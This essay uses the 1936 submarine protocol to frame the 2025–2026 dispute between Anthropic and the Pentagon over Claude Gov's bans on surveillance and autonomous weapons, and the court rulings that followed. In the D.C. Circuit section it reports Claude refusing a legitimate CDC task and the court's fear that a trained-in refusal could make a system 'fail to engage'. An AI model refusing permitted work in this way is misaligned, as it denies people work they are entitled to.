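The London protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before taking its passengers and crew to safety, unless it refused to stop or resisted a search. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany accepted the rule. But a submarine had little room for a ship's crew and became an easy target once it surfaced to give a warning. Germany abandoned the rule in stages after war began in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor.

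The adversary argument proved right. If the navy had obeyed the rule, more submariners would have died and submarines would have lost their main advantage, surprise. American submarines went on to sink more than half of Japan's merchant tonnage. Unreliability didn't stop navies from using submarines either. Many early American torpedoes ran too deep or failed to explode, and in 1944 one circled back and sank the *Tang*, the submarine that had fired it. The navy fixed the faults it found and continued the campaign.

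General-purpose AI has more in common with the submarine. Armed forces will already have the models for supply and staff work, and in a war they could remove a human approval step overnight if that made them faster. An enemy could not easily see the change, whereas a ship's owners soon learn that a submarine has sunk it without warning. A limit is more likely to last where breaking it brings little military gain, as with blinding lasers. Human control of nuclear launch is probably such a limit, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

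## When a military customer rejects the developer's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Other developers had loosened their limits on military work before the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept its ban on developing weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

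### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The fullest public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

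Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the commercial models. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

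In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth extended this condition to all AI contracts in his January 2026 strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from 4 December.

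Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy phone location records from commercial data brokers, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Better models might eventually remove his objection about weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

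He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

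The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Because the bans on Claude Gov were only contractual, Anthropic could easily have carried out an order to supply the existing model without them. An order to train a new model that refused fewer requests would have been harder to justify under the Act, since Anthropic would have had to make something it did not sell. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on either kind of order. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and using the Act would have treated it as essential.

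On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3.47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both hold Pentagon cloud contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

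The orders also ended or suspended the use of Claude at agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, suspended access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days (by about 1 September) and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

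### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems, such as a network switch that secretly lets a foreign intelligence service read the traffic. The laws are similar, but Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (the 2011 law) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 law) |
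|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
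| Whether the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements | Yes | No, it was responding to the refusal of a contract term |
| Whether the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic first | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the matter was urgent |

The courts disagreed partly because of the wording of the laws. They also drew different conclusions about the Pentagon's motives and how urgently it had to act, although the same official made both designations on the same day.

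### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled that the 2011 law covers covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no access to a model once it is deployed, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

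The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. In his letters, he asserted that none would work, without discussing any. The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to use its normal procedures to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years, granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. It raised concerns about trust only after the dispute became public, and Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum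 justifying the designation.

The timing also somewhat supports the government's case. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the contract term. Anthropic might therefore have been designated even if it had refused privately. But it is hard to see why a contract dispute alone would have required a ban at health agencies or a boycott by every military contractor. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the boycott.

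Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without notice or a chance to reply. She rejected one of Anthropic's five claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2011 law.

Judge Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. She had already made clear in her preliminary injunction of 26 March that it could move to other AI suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

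### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Trump's order.

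On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the 2018 law when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, because this training changes how the product works. Anthropic argued that the word covers only malicious acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. The judges disagreed and held that the law applies to what a supplier does to the product, whatever its reasons.

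Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. As evidence, it cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users. Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using a commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

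The court also cited a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, reportedly the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

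Anthropic's lack of access to a deployed model does not fully resolve the majority's concern, because the company could train refusals into the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon would test that version, but tests can miss rare refusals.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" covers every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the judges accepted its findings on both points. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk.

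Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must either "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

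On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by all the circuit's active judges. It argued that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts of appeals seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more likely to succeed than most because of the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the novelty of the issue.

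While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. They can generally use it for unrelated business, although it isn't always clear whether office work such as payroll counts as part of a government contract.

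### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but soldiers and citizens have no vote on a company's terms of service. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer might have to know which company's model was in each system before giving an order. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile could not make that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but the example shows why a commander would not want to depend on a supplier's permission.

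This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, because a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose does not prevent the government from pursuing that purpose. Anthropic would have had an effective veto only if no other supplier could do the work, and Hegseth himself said he had many to choose from.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its engine fails in extreme cold can refuse to sell it for use in the Arctic, even if flying there is legal. Anthropic similarly knows a good deal about how its model fails, and the model may not be good enough for a task even if the task is lawful. The Pentagon can reply that it tests its weapons itself and knows far more than Anthropic about combat. But a supplier that remains unconvinced can reasonably decline the sale, especially if a fatal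 error would damage its reputation.

On surveillance, Anthropic was making more of a political judgement. It thought the law allowed too much, which in a democracy is normally for Congress to correct. Still, a company does not have to help with everything that is legal in the meantime. Former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their support shows that concern about the Pentagon's methods extended well beyond one company, although they may not all have shared Anthropic's view of surveillance or weapons.

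### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract wording it published lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds little to existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. If that is right, the contract offers some protection against later changes, such as the Pentagon rewriting its own directive.

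After the announcement drew criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. This is close to what Anthropic had wanted. But because the wording covers only "intentional" surveillance, an agency could still collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before the ban. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows any lawful government purpose. Its reported text states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful use on classified networks with further suppliers,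 including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia.

It is doubtful whether any of these companies can enforce its limits. A developer can enforce a contract only if it learns of a breach, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. OpenAI claimed stronger protection, saying it would run its models only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, keep control of its own safety software, and involve employees with security clearances. Keeping the model off a drone makes it harder to use the model to control the drone, but does not prevent military staff from using it to rank targets. Outsiders also cannot check how much OpenAI's employees see on a classified network.

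In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken business from his company, Anthropic, whose own two bans had no technical enforcement.

Training the model to refuse is probably the most dependable way to enforce a limit on a classified network, because it works even when the developer cannot see the requests. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such training can help justify a supply-chain designation. OpenAI or Google would take the same legal risk by training its military models to refuse a use that the Pentagon wanted.

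### Military use of Claude after the ban

The military continued to use Claude after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that US commanders used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February. Anthropic's exceptions did not forbid these uses as long as people decided whether to attack.

Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, while forbidding contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic argued that this was contradictory, because a product that might sabotage operations would be most dangerous inside the military's own systems. The continued use of Claude Gov did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, which described the government's remaining work with the company as limited. A six-month phase-out can also make sense if removing a risky product immediately would be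 more dangerous than keeping it that long.

The government's interest in Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, is harder to explain. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency began deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports cited in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a risk to national security the month before. These reports cover an early stage of Mythos's release, and it is unclear how much of Anthropic's technology the Pentagon still used after the September deadline for removing it.

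### What the refusal achieved

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped the US military from carrying out mass surveillance or using a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic withheld permission for uses the Pentagon was not planning. The permission could still have mattered later, because the Pentagon can change its plans and policies without asking Congress.

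By refusing, Anthropic avoided authorising either use of Claude. The refusal also drew public attention to contract terms that the Pentagon had been negotiating in private, which may have helped produce OpenAI's stricter surveillance clause. That clause could be the main practical limit to result from the dispute, although it binds only one supplier and is hard to enforce.

Most of Claude's work fell under neither exception, so tasks such as intelligence analysis could move to rivals. The Pentagon's schedule indicates that it expected the switch to take about six months, so any delay for the military was probably short. New projects may not have been delayed at all, since OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Mondaq describes contractors rebuilding their software around other models and competitors moving quickly to fill the gap. Once they have paid for that work, some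 customers may not return even if Anthropic wins its rehearing.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Each year's share was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in July. The designation put far more revenue at risk. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September it said that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a legal interest in giving a high estimate. The government pointed to the company's rapid growth in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the measures.

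Anthropic could afford the loss, and some consumers rewarded its stand by making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have failed before obtaining an injunction, which took Anthropic four weeks. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. By refusing a military use, those members now risk losing other Pentagon work, even if a court would eventually restore their sales to hospitals and civilian agencies.
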